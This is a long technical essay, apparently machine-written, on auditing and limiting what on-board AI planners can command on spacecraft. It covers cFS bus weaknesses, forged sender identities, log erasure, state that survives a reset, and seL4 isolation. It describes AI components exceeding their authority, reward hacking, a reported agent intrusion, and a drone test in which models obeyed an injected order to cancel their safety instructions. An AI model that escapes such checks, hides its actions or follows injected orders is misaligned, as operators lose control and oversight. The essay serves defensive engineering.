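# Detecting and Auditing Unauthorised Access to Spacecraft Control Systems by On-board AI Components

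## Spacecraft control, AI components and what counts as unauthorised access

A spacecraft's control system is the hardware and software that can change the vehicle's attitude (the direction it points), propulsion, power, radio, memory and operating mode. Operators on the ground and programs on board both send it commands. In 2025 and 2026, several teams put AI components among those programs. An AI component is a learned model or model-driven agent, together with its surrounding software, that runs on a spacecraft or in its ground system and can send requests or commands.

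The authority of each such component is what the mission's rules permit it to do. Unauthorised access is any reading, command or change outside that authority, whether caused by an intruder, a defect or the model's own decision. To control such access, engineers have to limit what the component can command, record what it does, detect when it exceeds its authority, contain it and reconstruct events afterwards. Much of this is ordinary computer security, but it is harder in orbit because nobody can physically reach the machine and the radio link is open for only minutes at a time.

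As an example, a hypothetical satellite photographs the Earth from a circular orbit 520 km up. It carries reaction wheels (flywheels that turn the satellite when a motor changes their speed), a few small thrusters and an AI planner. The planner may request pointing and image capture, but never a thruster firing.

### How a command reaches the hardware

Suppose an operator wants a satellite to point at Lisbon. Software at the control centre packs the instruction into a telecommand, a self-contained packet of one or more commands, and a ground station transmits it as the satellite passes over. On board, a receiver and a decoder recover the packet, and a command handler checks its form. The European rules for this stage come from ECSS, a body in which the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry associations write common standards. ECSS's *Space segment operability* (ECSS-E-ST-70-11C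 Rev.1, 2025) requires this check to reject any packet with the wrong length, a bad checksum or an invalid addressee.

A packet that passes goes on to the flight software, the programs that run the spacecraft. More than 40 NASA missions have used the core Flight System (cFS), an open-source framework for these programs. Landau's *core Flight System Overview* describes the cFS software bus, the message service through which applications exchange commands and data. One application publishes a message, and the bus routes it to the applications that subscribed to that kind of message. On the invented satellite, the attitude application receives the pointing command, works out the torques and passes them to the wheels.

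Some commands skip part of this route. Operators can load a schedule of commands, which the satellite then releases at their set times without radio contact. Pulse commands, used in emergencies, go from on-board electronics directly to a device without passing through software. On-board applications, including the AI planner, also issue their own commands.

The planner's requests therefore start on the software bus, downstream of the radio, and bypass the cryptography that protects the uplink. Whether anything else checks them depends on the mission. ECSS requires a level of security "commensurate with the mission needs". Authentication and authorisation of each telecommand appear in a note as measures that security *can* include, and the standard defines "can" as descriptive and non-binding. A mission team that judged its security needs to be modest could comply and still let the bus carry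 any well-formed request from inside the spacecraft.

Telemetry is the measurements and status reports that the spacecraft sends to the ground. Applications publish readings and events, and in cFS a core service logs the events and downlinks them. ECSS calls for the ground to be able to verify the acceptance, routing and execution of any telecommand from any source. If a command from an on-board application fails, the ground must get an anomaly report. If the command succeeds and matters to operations, it appears in the routine housekeeping telemetry along with everything else, even if it was unauthorised.

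### Between passes

A ground station can reach the satellite only while the satellite is above its horizon. Thummala, Rice and Falco (2026), in *Why is Space Cybersecurity Unique?*, set out the geometry. For a circular orbit at height $h$ above an Earth of radius $R$, with $a = R + h$ and $\mu$ the Earth's gravitational parameter, the orbital period $T$ and the longest possible pass $t$ follow from

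$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{a^3}{\mu}}, \qquad \cos\psi = \frac{R}{R+h}, \qquad t \approx \frac{T\psi}{\pi}$$

Here $\psi$ is the angle in radians, measured at the Earth's centre, between the station and the satellite as it rises or sets. At 520 km, the period is 95 minutes and the pass lasts just under 12. This agrees with *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), which reports passes of about 12 minutes at most for InnoCube, a German research satellite in a 520 km orbit. The invented satellite is therefore out of a given station's reach for at least 83 minutes of every orbit, and for the whole orbit when its track misses the station.

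Operators and spacecraft can exchange little data during these windows. Thummala and colleagues give the example of a CubeSat (a small satellite built from standard-sized units) with an uplink of 9.6 kilobits per second and ten minutes of contact a day. Its operators can send at most about 720 kilobytes a day. Full flight software images are often tens of megabytes, and a 20-megabyte replacement would take four weeks to send. On the downlink, bandwidth and power budgets limit how much an operator can log and monitor. Memory is also limited. Landau says that many NASA missions still run with about 16 megabytes of RAM and 8 megabytes of storage.

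InnoCube's flight is well documented, but the telemetry its team published has no separate sample for about half of the AI controller's torque commands, because the attitude software runs once a second and the telemetry has one sample every two seconds.

Fault management handles failures between passes, using on-board functions that detect a failure, isolate it and restore safe operation. ECSS arranges these functions in layers. Each failure should be handled at the lowest possible level, and what one level cannot handle goes up to the next, with the ground at the top. To avoid false alarms, a check on a measured value must not trigger on a single sample. When on-board recovery is not enough, the spacecraft enters safe mode, a minimal operating state that it can sustain alone for much longer than the ground needs to react, and in which operators can always communicate with it to carry out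 a recovery. Thummala and colleagues point out that safe mode puts the spacecraft's survival ahead of detailed observation. This is sensible engineering, but it makes investigation harder.

All of these mechanisms detect failures. They do not flag a short thruster firing that leaves temperatures, voltages and spin rates within their limits, regardless of who or what ordered it.

### AI components flown or tested by late 2026

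Systems that only advise have the least authority. Space Llama, from the consultancy Booz Allen and the technology company Meta, is a language model aboard the International Space Station (ISS). Mousist (2025), in *ASTREA*, describes it as an aid for astronauts with technical documents and predictive maintenance, and adds that its makers did not design it for autonomous mission control. By that description, it issues no commands, and a wrong answer can do harm only if a person acts on it. Boeing (2026) reports a ground prototype of a language model that runs on space-grade hardware, summarises problems and suggests fixes. Boeing does not claim to have flown it, but wants later versions to carry out "limited, tested actions" under safety rules.

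Mousist's system, ASTREA, supervised one subsystem in orbit in September 2025. It ran on a payload computer outside the International Space Station's Columbus module. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters received summaries of how well a separate learned controller was keeping the computer cool. The model could change only one number, the coefficient that sets how much the controller experiments. The controller could change the speed and power state of 15 processor cores. This arrangement gave the model no route to the station's own systems.

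When the model reviewed its data every 15 minutes, the average count of temperature violations rose from 66 to 82. Mousist attributes this partly to advice that was out of date on arrival, since some answers took eight minutes. With a review every 90 minutes, once per orbit, the count fell to 22. The size of the effect is uncertain because the spread between runs was wide (66 ± 24 against 82 ± 33 in the first comparison) and both comparisons use identical baseline figures. The bad advice was harmful but fully authorised, which shows that a component can do damage without unauthorised access, since that depends on permission.

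Attitude control is a large step up because the model's output now moves the vehicle. Djebko and colleagues trained a neural network in simulation by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical reward) and uploaded it to the InnoCube satellite. On 30 October 2025, the network turned the satellite to a commanded attitude and settled to within one degree in 114 seconds. Its only outputs were torque requests for three reaction wheels, and software clipped these to fixed limits. A separate module, the Safety Cage, monitored telemetry and would switch the controller off if, for example, the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis. An operator would then have to reset the system. The team has published its flight data, so outsiders can check the performance.

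Nine months later, the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) announced a similar test. According to AFRL (2026), a neural network controlled a CubeSat's orientation within a single orbit and without human intervention. AFRL calls the flight a "pivotal shift" to AI that directly commands orientation, although the German test came first. It does not give pointing figures or say which actuators the network drove. AFRL also flew "watchdogs", meant to detect situations outside what engineers had verified, and "guardrails", meant to step in near a safety boundary. It ran both in "shadow mode", which showed how they would have responded to the network. AFRL does not describe any other protection that was active during the flight, so it is unclear what would have stopped a bad command.

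The broadest remit so far belongs to Hivemind, software that the defence company Shield AI calls an AI pilot. Shield AI (2026) reports that Hivemind ran on a NOVI Space satellite and led a constellation made up of that satellite and five virtual ones. It balanced imaging tasks, battery charge, spacecraft health and pointing. Over 24 hours, the real satellite executed 189 commands that Hivemind had generated and that SAFE, a framework from the simulation company Sedaro, had approved. These are the makers' own figures. The announcement does not give the number of commands SAFE refused, so readers cannot tell whether the approval step blocked any. It also does not mention propulsion, so the word "pilot" is not evidence that Hivemind fired thrusters.

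A system that can request a wider range of functions is not necessarily more dangerous. Hivemind touched more functions than AFRL's network did, but according to its makers, every command it executed had first passed a check by a second program.

The announcements from AFRL and Shield AI mention no case of an AI component taking unauthorised control of a spacecraft, but such a case would be unlikely to appear in a press release. Pultarova's *An AI cyberattack could trigger a satellite apocalypse* cites Clémence Poirier, a security researcher at ETH Zurich, who says that there has been no known AI-enabled cyberattack on space systems so far, although a Russian hacking group has used language models to research satellite communications. Her statement concerns outside attackers who use AI, so it does not settle whether an on-board component has ever exceeded its permissions.

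### What the autonomy levels measure

ECSS grades how independently a spacecraft carries out its normal mission, in four levels.

| Level | How the spacecraft executes its mission | What it needs on board |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Under ground control, with limited on-board capability for safety | Stored commands for safety issues; the ground controls normal operations in real time |
| E2 | Pre-planned operations that the ground has defined | A scheduler that stores commands for later release |
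| E3 | Adaptive operations | Responses to events; on-board control procedures |
| E4 | Goal-oriented operations | Re-planning of the mission towards its goals |

The invented satellite reaches E4 if its planner can drop a cloudy target and re-plan the day around a clear one. The levels are a poor guide to risk because they measure independence from the ground and leave out what a component can control. An E2 satellite may fire its thrusters from an uploaded schedule, while an E4 planner may control only a camera. InnoCube's controller did no mission planning but drove the wheels directly. An auditor therefore needs both the level and a list of what each component can command.

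### The thruster command at 03:12

Suppose a satellite executes a correctly formatted thruster command from its planner at 03:12, with no ground station in view. The same packet could have three different causes.

An intruder may have used the planner as a tool, for instance through a tampered update or a weakness in the flight software. Even without AI, commands that look legitimate have already damaged the ground side of space systems. Thummala and colleagues describe the February 2022 attack on Viasat's KA-SAT network, in which the attackers used trusted access to issue legitimate management commands and wiped the memory of tens of thousands of user terminals. The attack did not harm the satellite.

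The planner may also be defective. A fault in its code could put the wrong message type on a valid request, and so could bad input. InnoCube's wheel sensors, for example, sometimes show sudden jumps of more than 150 revolutions per minute that do not match the true speed. On-board rules are also vulnerable to bad input, because software evaluates them against an estimate of the satellite's position and attitude. If the estimate is wrong, a rule can pass a command that it should block.

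The remaining possibility is that the action originated with the model itself. Even with no interference, code running as written and sound inputs, a model can produce a thruster request, perhaps because a slightly different orbit would put more targets in the camera's view. Evidence that models overstep in this way comes from ground tests and from incidents such as the July 2026 intrusion into the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

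Defects and choices are hard to separate, because one could call every unwanted choice a defect of training. InnoCube's first controller fits neither label well. It learned in a simulation with no limit on how fast the satellite could turn. After deployment and before the first test, the team imposed a limit of 20 degrees per second. Djebko and colleagues acknowledge that the controller might exceed this limit when turning to a distant attitude. Exceeding it would not have meant that anything was broken, since the limit was imposed after training ended. The team retrained the network with a penalty for turning faster than 10 degrees per second. They added a second penalty for jerky commands to prevent reward hacking, in which a model collects reward in a way its designers did not intend.

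Distinguishing between an intrusion, a coding fault and an action the model chose is still useful to an investigator, because the remedies differ. After an intrusion, the operator has to close the way in and distrust everything the intruder could have reached. A coding fault needs a patch. If the model chose the action, a clean reinstallation won't help, because the intact software will do the same again in similar circumstances.

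How the planner was able to send the command is a separate question. ECSS defines authorisation as the right of an authenticated entity to perform a function or access data, but the software may not enforce rights as the mission's rules define them. Privilege escalation means gaining technical abilities beyond those a component was assigned. The planner escalated its privileges if the bus normally blocks thruster messages from it and it found or received a way round the block. If the bus would have carried such a message at any time since launch, the planner exceeded its authority without escalation, and a monitor for escalation would not have detected it.

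AI components added to a finished design are likely to inherit excessive permissions. The InnoCube experiment began after the satellite's design was complete, and Shield AI presents its flight as proof that satellites "not originally designed for autonomy" can run Hivemind. InnoCube's team responded by giving the network a narrow output and adding a monitor. A more hurried team might connect the new component to the bus with whatever access an older application had.

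The usual protection for dangerous commands does not close this gap. ECSS requires at least two separate command actions, typically one to arm and one to fire, for any function that could permanently degrade the mission if it ran at the wrong time. This is a good defence against a stray packet, but a planner that can publish the second message can probably publish the first as well.

By the next pass the firing is over, and its traces may be faint. Thummala and colleagues observe that a small unauthorised change of velocity can displace a satellite by kilometres along its orbit over some weeks, while remaining comparable to the effects of air drag and routine station keeping. Their formula gives only a part that oscillates with each orbit. The steady drift comes from another term of the same equations of motion and equals three times the velocity change multiplied by the elapsed time. A change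 of one millimetre per second puts the satellite about 1.8 km from its expected position after a week. Correcting the orbit uses more propellant, which nobody can replace.

The operators will want to know who sent the command, and ECSS requires every telecommand packet to identify its source. But according to the accompanying note, the source of a command released from the on-board schedule is the ground segment. If the planner has permission to write to that schedule, its thruster command could appear in the ground's records as one sent by the operators.

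## Finding out what each component is able to do

If the ground's records can attribute the planner's command to the operators, an investigator can't rely on those records alone to find out who fired the thrusters. A list of the components that could have sent the command, made before launch, would help. For each component, this inventory records what the mission's rules permit it to do and what the software would let it do. The permitted actions come from the mission's documents. The possible actions are harder to find, because design documents describe how engineers expect a component to behave, which may not include everything it can do.

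Vanlyssel, Roman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Without Boundaries*, offer a method, which they developed on cFS. They ask five questions about a component:

- Where does it run, and what privileges and resources does it get there?
- Does it have an identity of its own, and does that identity stay attached to its actions?
- Which components and services can it message, and does anything check those messages against a policy?
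- Does the system record its actions well enough for someone to notice them and trace them back?
- Which of its effects survive a restart?

An engineer needs all five answers, because a weakness in one place can undo a safeguard in another. A planner that cannot send messages to the thrusters might still be able to overwrite the memory of an application that can.

To answer the questions for cFS, the team read the documentation, then the source code, startup scripts and configurations of reference missions. The documentation describes intended behaviour, the code contains the functions a component can actually call, and the configuration determines which restrictions are turned on for a mission. Because reading can miss a check somewhere in the assembled system, the team also wrote a test application and ran it in NOS3, NASA's small-satellite simulator, which runs real flight software against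 simulated hardware.

The test application had no extra privileges and used only documented interfaces. The threat model assumes that malicious code is already inside one component, for instance through a tampered update or an insider. It also assumes no other software flaws, no changes to the framework and no bypass of controls the system enforces. The team ran five experiments, each with a defined success condition, and all five succeeded.

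Although the experiments simulate an attacker, the results also matter for defects and for actions a model chooses, because the bus handles a message the same way whatever caused it. The likelihood differs by cause, since an attacker looks for these abilities and a coding fault would trigger them only by accident. The experiments do not show how often a planning model would use them.

### What cFS lets an application do

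When a cFS spacecraft boots, a core service reads a startup script, then loads and starts each application listed in it. According to Vanlyssel and colleagues, this process includes no cryptographic check that the program is the one the engineers approved, and no step that assigns privileges. All the applications then run in a single address space, sharing one region of memory with no barrier between them. They also share one programming interface to the core services. An application needs it for routine work such as sending messages, but can also use it to restart other applications or change the spacecraft's clock.

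The corresponding experiment tested whether an application could control another one that it neither owned nor supervised. The test application deleted, restarted and reloaded an unrelated mission application. InnoCube's team relied on a safety monitor, the Safety Cage, to switch off a misbehaving controller. If engineers built such a monitor as an ordinary cFS application, the component it was monitoring could switch it off.

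cFS does give each application a unique identification number, which stays fixed for as long as the application runs. The trouble is that the number doesn't travel with the application's messages. A receiver gets a command without any authenticated sender, so it can't apply a rule such as "accept this only from the attitude application". The experiment on identity confirmed this and also found that the test application could issue an event report under another application's number. A source field of the kind ECSS requires in telecommand packets would help only if something other than the sender filled it in or verified it.

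The software bus checks little beyond a message's form, and it doesn't restrict which applications may publish or subscribe to a given type of message. NOS3 includes CryptoLib, NASA's library for securing the link between spacecraft and ground, but this protection stops at the radio interface. In the experiment on messaging, the test application published a valid command for a device unrelated to its role, and the device changed state. The published account doesn't name the device, so it may not have been a thruster. However, NOS3's *Components*, part of the simulator's manual, describes the thrusters as one more component with its own flight application and command table, and describes no special protection for them.

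cFS keeps three kinds of log. The system and performance logs hold diagnostic messages and timing marks, such as when an application started or crashed. Applications choose what to write there. These logs leave out messages between applications, access to devices and file activity, they don't reach the ground automatically, and an application can clear them. The event log is better, since cFS attaches the sender's identification number to each event and downlinks the events to the operators. But any application can set filters that discard events before anyone sees them, and any application can erase the local copy. Because an application can also supply a false identification number, even a complete event log is weak evidence of who did what.

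Vanlyssel and colleagues had the rightful controller and the test application issue the same device command, then compared all the records available afterwards: logs, telemetry, bus traffic, command responses and ground-station data. None of these reliably showed which of the two had sent the command. This is probably the most serious of the five results for an investigator, because the records had no trustworthy field for the sender, so the test application could go unidentified without tampering with anything.

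Restarting the computer may not help either. The startup script is stored in non-volatile memory, so the same programs load again. cFS also has a Critical Data Store, where applications can save data to recover after a reset. In the last experiment, the test application triggered a processor reset, recovered its saved state and resumed its altered behaviour without any new instruction. An AI planner has good reasons to use such a store, such as keeping its list of targets or a record of which images failed. An inventory therefore has to record what data the planner saves and which of its later decisions depend on that data.

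### OnAIR, an AI platform among the 18 components

NOS3's default configuration has 18 operational components, including cameras, sun sensors, reaction wheels, the radio, the thrusters and CryptoLib. Vanlyssel and colleagues checked each one for the interfaces or resources that their attacks need, and found that every component was open to at least one attack. When an attack did not apply to a component, it was because the component lacked some function, such as a device to control, rather than because a protection blocked the attack.

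One of the 18 is OnAIR, which is an open-source platform from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center rather than a model. In *OnAIR*, Gizzi, Chase and colleagues (2025) describe how the platform passes incoming data through modules that researchers write in Python. Some modules turn raw readings into higher-level descriptions, some learn from them and some plan. A final set combines the results into a decision, which the platform can send out as an action. OnAIR's abilities on a given vehicle therefore depend almost entirely on the modules that a team installs.

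OnAIR had different roles in its two NASA deployments. On SCENIC, an experimental payload outside the International Space Station, it read one telemetry packet of forty values every four seconds. It applied a Kalman filter, a method that predicts each reading from earlier ones, and wrote the results to a file for the ground. OnAIR ran alongside cFS for four days without error, and Gizzi and colleagues report no commands to the spacecraft. In a methane survey in Alaska, OnAIR modules chose a drone's next location and commanded it to fly there.

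NASA's descriptions of OnAIR's maturity also differ. *The Onboard Artificial Intelligence Research (OnAIR) Platform* (Gizzi, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) claims level 7 on NASA's nine-level technology readiness scale, based on the flight experiment. In its public code repository, NASA describes the platform as a way to explore research concepts in a simulated environment. A mission team that adopts OnAIR from the repository should probably treat it as research software.

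As shipped with the simulator, OnAIR reads only a sample packet, as a proof of concept. According to NOS3's manual, a user can reconfigure it to receive any packet on the bus. The configuration file shows what OnAIR currently receives, but whether it limits what OnAIR can receive depends on who can change it. If the AI component, or anything it can command, can rewrite the file, the inventory should list every packet as readable.

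What a component can do also depends on how OnAIR connects to the flight software. Marshall (2023), in *The On-board AI Research Platform*, acknowledges that cFS lacks process isolation, meaning separate protected memory for each program. His team therefore had a cFS application launch OnAIR as a separate process, which should prevent a fault in a Python module from overwriting the attitude application's data. But in Marshall's design the process can still use the software bus through a bridge, and can use other cFS services through remote procedure calls, which are requests for another program to run a function. Swartwout, in *JSC's Experience with core Flight System (cFS)*, describes the bridge software as two-way. Unless a mission restricts what the process can do through the bridge and the calls, a model running in it may be able to request much of what it could have done from inside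 the flight software.

Vanlyssel and colleagues' published list does not match components to attacks, so a mission team can't use it to find out which abilities OnAIR had in the researchers' tests. Observing the SCENIC flight would not have shown everything its component could do either. Four days of traffic would have yielded one incoming packet and one output file, an accurate record of the component's activity that reveals little about what else it could have requested.

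### Whether other frameworks do better

Vanlyssel and colleagues also checked four other open-source flight software frameworks for the same weaknesses. F Prime, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, flew on the Mars helicopter. NanoSat MO, a European Space Agency (ESA) framework, flew on ESA's OPS-SAT satellite, and CORDET-C2 flew on ESA's CHEOPS telescope. KubOS is a Linux-based platform, and there is little public evidence that it has flown. In the table, "yes" means that the weakness is present, and "partial" means that the framework reduces it or that the answer depends on how a mission configures the framework.

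| Framework | Weak isolation | No authenticated attribution | No mandatory authorisation | No protected audit log | Incomplete trusted recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cFS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| F Prime | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| KubOS | Partial | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial |
| NanoSat MO | Partial | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CORDET-C2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

KubOS and NanoSat MO scored better for isolation because they run each application as a separate process. Neither requires strict confinement, so a mission that keeps the default settings may get less protection than separate processes would suggest. KubOS can also restore an earlier image of its operating system, but this leaves the user data partition intact, including any files that a compromised application left there.

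F Prime and cFS have the same answers in the table, but they differ in at least one important way. Engineers normally fix the connections between F Prime components when they build the software, and each connection accepts only certain kinds of data. This limits intended communication far more than an open bus does. F Prime still gets a "yes" because components in one deployment typically share memory and operating-system privileges, and because the framework doesn't require authorisation for each call. An inventory of an F Prime satellite would start from a diagram of actual connections, while on cFS it would have to start by assuming that any component can message any other.

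The evidence for these four frameworks is also weaker, because the team relied on documentation and selected source code and ran none of the five experiments on them. Several of the answers are based on the documentation not mentioning a safeguard, which does not show that an attack would succeed.

The evidence for cFS is stronger but comes from a simulator. NOS3 preserves how applications run and exchange messages, but it doesn't reproduce every feature of a flight computer's processor, timing, hardware protection or recovery. For example, a physical interlock on a thruster valve could block a command that succeeds in NOS3. Individual missions may also have added controls without publishing them. The threat model assumes that a component is already compromised, so the experiments don't measure how easy it is to compromise one. The results therefore don't show that an attacker could take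 over every mission that uses cFS.

Sources other than Vanlyssel and colleagues support the findings about isolation and the open bus. Marshall's slides, which come from NASA itself, also describe the missing process isolation. SPARTA, the Aerospace Corporation's catalogue of attack techniques against spacecraft, lists flat on-board networks, where every subsystem can communicate without segmentation or authentication, as a weakness attackers may exploit. The detailed findings on logs and false identities rest mainly on Vanlyssel and colleagues' work, so a mission team should repeat those tests on its own build.

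### Why engineers trusted every component

These designs made sense for the missions that produced them. Jero, Furgala and colleagues explain in *Securing the Satellite Software Stack* that satellite engineers put safety and availability ahead of integrity and confidentiality, roughly the reverse of the usual order in computer security. A program that detects an attack on an office network can shut down the affected process, but shutting down the wrong process on a satellite might lose the vehicle. Some abilities that look alarming in the experiments are useful because they help keep the satellite safe and available. A health monitor, for instance, has to be able to restart a frozen application.

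Historically, engineers focused on encrypting the radio link. If the link is secure and every program on board comes from a trusted team, checks between those programs seem to add cost without much benefit. They also add delay. Singh, Pollack and Schoening (2026) point out in *AerLock* that flight software has to respond within fixed times, so a security check must not block it or make its timing unpredictable.

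Shared services also save a lot of work. Swartwout, of NASA's Johnson Space Center, says that a cFS project can have a rough architecture running within days of starting, and that developers can run the same code on a desktop, in a test laboratory and on the spacecraft. NASA establishes trust in safety-critical code before launch by having engineers trace each requirement to code and tests, reviewers inspect the work, and a separate organisation verify it.

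Certification suits code whose behaviour follows from requirements that a reviewer can read. It is less reassuring for a learned model, whose behaviour comes from training, because a reviewer can't trace each decision to a line of code. It is also less reassuring for software from outside suppliers. Jero and colleagues give the example of a malicious driver in a vendor's software package, which would arrive with high privileges and never need to break the link's encryption. They argue that designers should assume from the start that part of the software may already be compromised. Certification should therefore be used to reduce the number of bad components, and the architecture should limit the damage from those that get through.

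Missions can add some of the missing protection with tools such as NASA's AerLock, which authenticates messages between applications within one cFS system. The sender calls a library function that seals the message, and the receiver calls another that verifies it. If verification fails, the system can drop the message and report a security event. Singh and colleagues plan to have an initial version of a central manager for keys and policies in fiscal year 2026 and a full version in 2027.

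AerLock may not be available to every cFS user. NASA planned to release a government-only version of cFS with enhanced security in mid-2025, and SpaceNews' *The software behind Artemis, Gateway and America's defense in space deserves its own strategy* places AerLock in that version. A university or company that builds on the open-source release should check whether its copy includes AerLock.

On a satellite that had AerLock, the answers on identity and messaging would improve. AerLock would not separate the applications' memory, which other work aims to do, for example by moving cFS to seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel. Singh and colleagues' presentation includes no test against a malicious application in the same address space, so it remains unclear how well the keys would stay secret there. Authentication also doesn't establish permission. If the planner seals a thruster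 request with its own key, the request is genuine even if the planner isn't allowed to use the thrusters, so a separate check still has to refuse it.

### The inventory for the example satellite

Suppose the invented satellite runs cFS much as NASA publishes it, without AerLock or added memory protection, and its AI planner is an ordinary cFS application. The inventory below then follows from the mission's rules and the cFS findings.

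| Question | Permitted by the mission | Possible on this software |
|---|---|---|
| Where does it run? | Use its own memory and processor time | Read or overwrite other applications' memory; restart or delete other applications; change the clock |
| Does its identity stay with it? | Act under its own name | Send commands with no authenticated sender; issue event reports under another application's number |
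| Whom can it message? | Request pointing from the attitude application and images from the camera | Publish any well-formed command on the bus, including thruster commands and commands to the on-board scheduler |
| Are its actions recorded? | Report every request and its outcome | Act without reporting; filter out events; erase local logs |
| What survives a restart? | Keep its target list | Keep any state it saves; trigger a processor reset and resume from that state |

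The messaging row of the inventory shows that the planner would have needed no privilege escalation to send the 03:12 thruster command. This satellite's bus would have carried such a command from the planner at any time since launch. The inventory doesn't prove that the planner sent it, however, because every other application on the bus could have published the same command.

A list of a component's direct abilities can also omit effects it can cause indirectly. Suppose the attitude application automatically fires the thrusters to slow the reaction wheels when they spin too fast. A long series of pointing requests, each of them permitted, could then lead to a thruster firing that the planner never requested. To find such cases, the engineer has to follow each permitted message to its receiver and note what the receiver may do in response. For the planner, this means tracing two routes, one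 through the attitude application and one through the camera. A component with broader permissions would have many more routes to trace.

Each entry in the column of possible actions should cite its evidence, such as a passage in the documentation, a function in the code, a configuration setting or a test on the mission's own build. An entry based only on documentation deserves less confidence than one tested in a simulator. If the team has no evidence either way, listing the action as possible is safer. The team also has to revisit the inventory after every software upload, because a new module or a changed subscription can let a component do more even when the mission's rules stay the same.

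If the engineers moved the planner into a separate process, as NASA's team did with OnAIR, and a test confirmed the separation, they could remove the entry about overwriting other applications' memory. They would keep the thruster entry until they restricted what the bridge to the bus accepts.

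## Limiting what an AI component can reach and command

According to the inventory, the planner can do much more than the few things it is permitted to do. Engineers close this gap by removing abilities until only the permitted ones are left. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out two principles they can use. Least privilege means that every program gets only the privileges its job requires. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. A thruster driver that checked messages from the planner but accepted anything from the on-board scheduler would violate complete mediation, because the planner could reach the driver through the scheduler without being checked.

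Software at an enforcement point compares each request with the policy and allows or refuses it. The enforcement point has to be outside the AI component, because an intruder who controls the component also controls any check inside it, and a defect that corrupts the component's requests may corrupt the check too. Training a planner never to request a thruster firing makes such a request less likely but can't rule it out.

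Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, built a server that sits between a language model and a drone's autopilot and checks every command. In one simulated mission, they told the model that all earlier safety instructions were cancelled and ordered it to cut the motors, climb to 5,000 metres and erase the flight logs. Some models kept trying to follow these orders for several turns. The server applied the same checks to every model and blocked the climb every time because it exceeded a fixed altitude limit. The researchers ran the tests in a simulator and covered only attacks they had thought of.

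### Separate memory and processor time

An enforcement point is useless if the planner can overwrite it. This could happen on the example satellite because cFS applications share one region of memory. Running the planner as a separate process prevents it. The kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system, gives each process a map of the memory it may use, and only the kernel can change that map. The processor blocks any access outside it.

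The limits on an AI component then depend on the kernel. Heiser (2026) notes in *seL4* that mainstream operating systems contain tens of millions of lines of code. At the usual estimate of one to three faults per thousand lines, that implies thousands of faults. A microkernel reduces the risk by keeping only the essential functions in privileged mode and running services such as drivers and file systems as ordinary processes. The seL4 microkernel has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines, few enough for its developers to prove mathematically that the code meets its specification.

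Separate memory doesn't stop the planner from using up processor time. SwRI, the Southwest Research Institute in Texas, says it works on seL4 partly because programs that share a flight computer can deprive one another of processor time as well as corrupt one another. The kernel can prevent this by giving each process a time budget. In Heiser's example, a network driver may run for 2 microseconds in every 10, so it never takes more than 20% of the processor. On the example satellite, limiting the planner to 30 milliseconds in every 100 would leave the attitude application enough time to control the wheels, however long a plan took. seL4 can also count the time a service spends on a request against the budget of the process that made the request, so a planner that flooded the camera application with messages would use up its own budget.

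Another option is to put the AI component on a separate computer, as Mousist did with ASTREA. This separates memory and processor time without relying on a shared kernel. But the cable between the computers still carries messages, and the flight computer may accept them without enough checking. McAmis, Willison and colleagues used cFS to show that common space software platforms are poorly equipped to handle malicious peripherals, meaning hostile devices attached to the spacecraft's network. A payload computer running a misbehaving model would be such a device.

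SPARTA warns that process isolation does not replace access control, since authorised messages and shared resources still cross the boundary between processes. The planner still has to send its pointing requests to other processes, so access control needs to limit which messages it can send and to which processes.

### Capabilities

A capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and the operations its holder may perform on it. In seL4, the kernel stores these tokens in its own memory, and a process can use only the ones it holds, so it can't gain access by guessing a name or number. When the example satellite starts, the planner might receive capabilities for its own memory, a time budget and one channel to an enforcement point. Without a capability for the thruster driver, it can't address a message to the thrusters.

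Many other systems use access-control lists, in which each resource has a list of permitted users and the system looks up the requester's identity at each access. Lists are familiar and easy to read, but the system has to identify the requester reliably, which an unmodified cFS bus can't do. With capabilities, the channel itself identifies the sender. If only the planner holds the sending end of a channel, any message that arrives on it came from the planner, regardless of the sender named in the message.

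A process can also derive a copy of a capability, with the same or fewer rights, and pass it on. This is convenient when the attitude application has to share a buffer with the camera, but it means the engineer has to check both the initial distribution and which processes could later pass the planner a capability it should not have. The owner of a capability can revoke it, along with any copies the owner has delegated, which matters when operators have to contain a suspected component.

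### What the seL4 proof covers

The central proof shows that seL4's C code implements its specification. Further proofs show that the specified kernel can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability. Separate tools check that the compiled program means the same as the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. According to Heiser, this verification rules out common kernel flaws such as stack overflows and out-of-bounds array accesses.

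Several of the proof's conditions matter in orbit. The proof assumes that the boot code and a small amount of assembly code are correct. It covers only a single processor core and doesn't cover information that leaks through timing. In March 2026, Heiser wrote that the proof of confidentiality for 64-bit Arm processors was unfinished and expected by the middle of the year. The version of seL4 with time budgets had no proof yet, and he expected one in 2027. A mission that uses these budgets to keep the planner from starving the attitude application therefore relies on code without a completed proof.

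The proof also assumes that the hardware works correctly, and Heiser notes that irradiation can invalidate this assumption. Jero and colleagues explain that cosmic rays regularly flip bits in satellite electronics, and that short missions often use ordinary commercial processors and accept some errors. A flipped bit in a memory map could, in principle, give the planner access to a region of memory it was not meant to reach. Error-correcting memory and radiation-hardened processors make this less likely, so the choice of hardware is part of the security case.

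Even with perfect hardware, the seL4 kernel enforces only the policy it receives. If a configuration file gives the planner a channel to the thrusters, seL4 will deliver the planner's commands to them as specified.

### Three attempts to secure flight software

Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory have ported cFS to seL4. Furgala, Jero and colleagues report that the port worked but took more than a year and needed many operating-system services that seL4 leaves out. The main difficulty, according to *Porting NASA core Flight System to Magnetite on seL4* (Furgala, 2025), was that earlier seL4 tools mostly assumed engineers would fix every thread, lock and channel in advance, whereas cFS lets operators and applications start, stop, add and remove other applications during flight. The team's first prototype had a hard-coded list of applications and an estimated ceiling on resources. The researchers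 found this too restrictive, so they wrote Magnetite, an operating system that can create resources while it runs.

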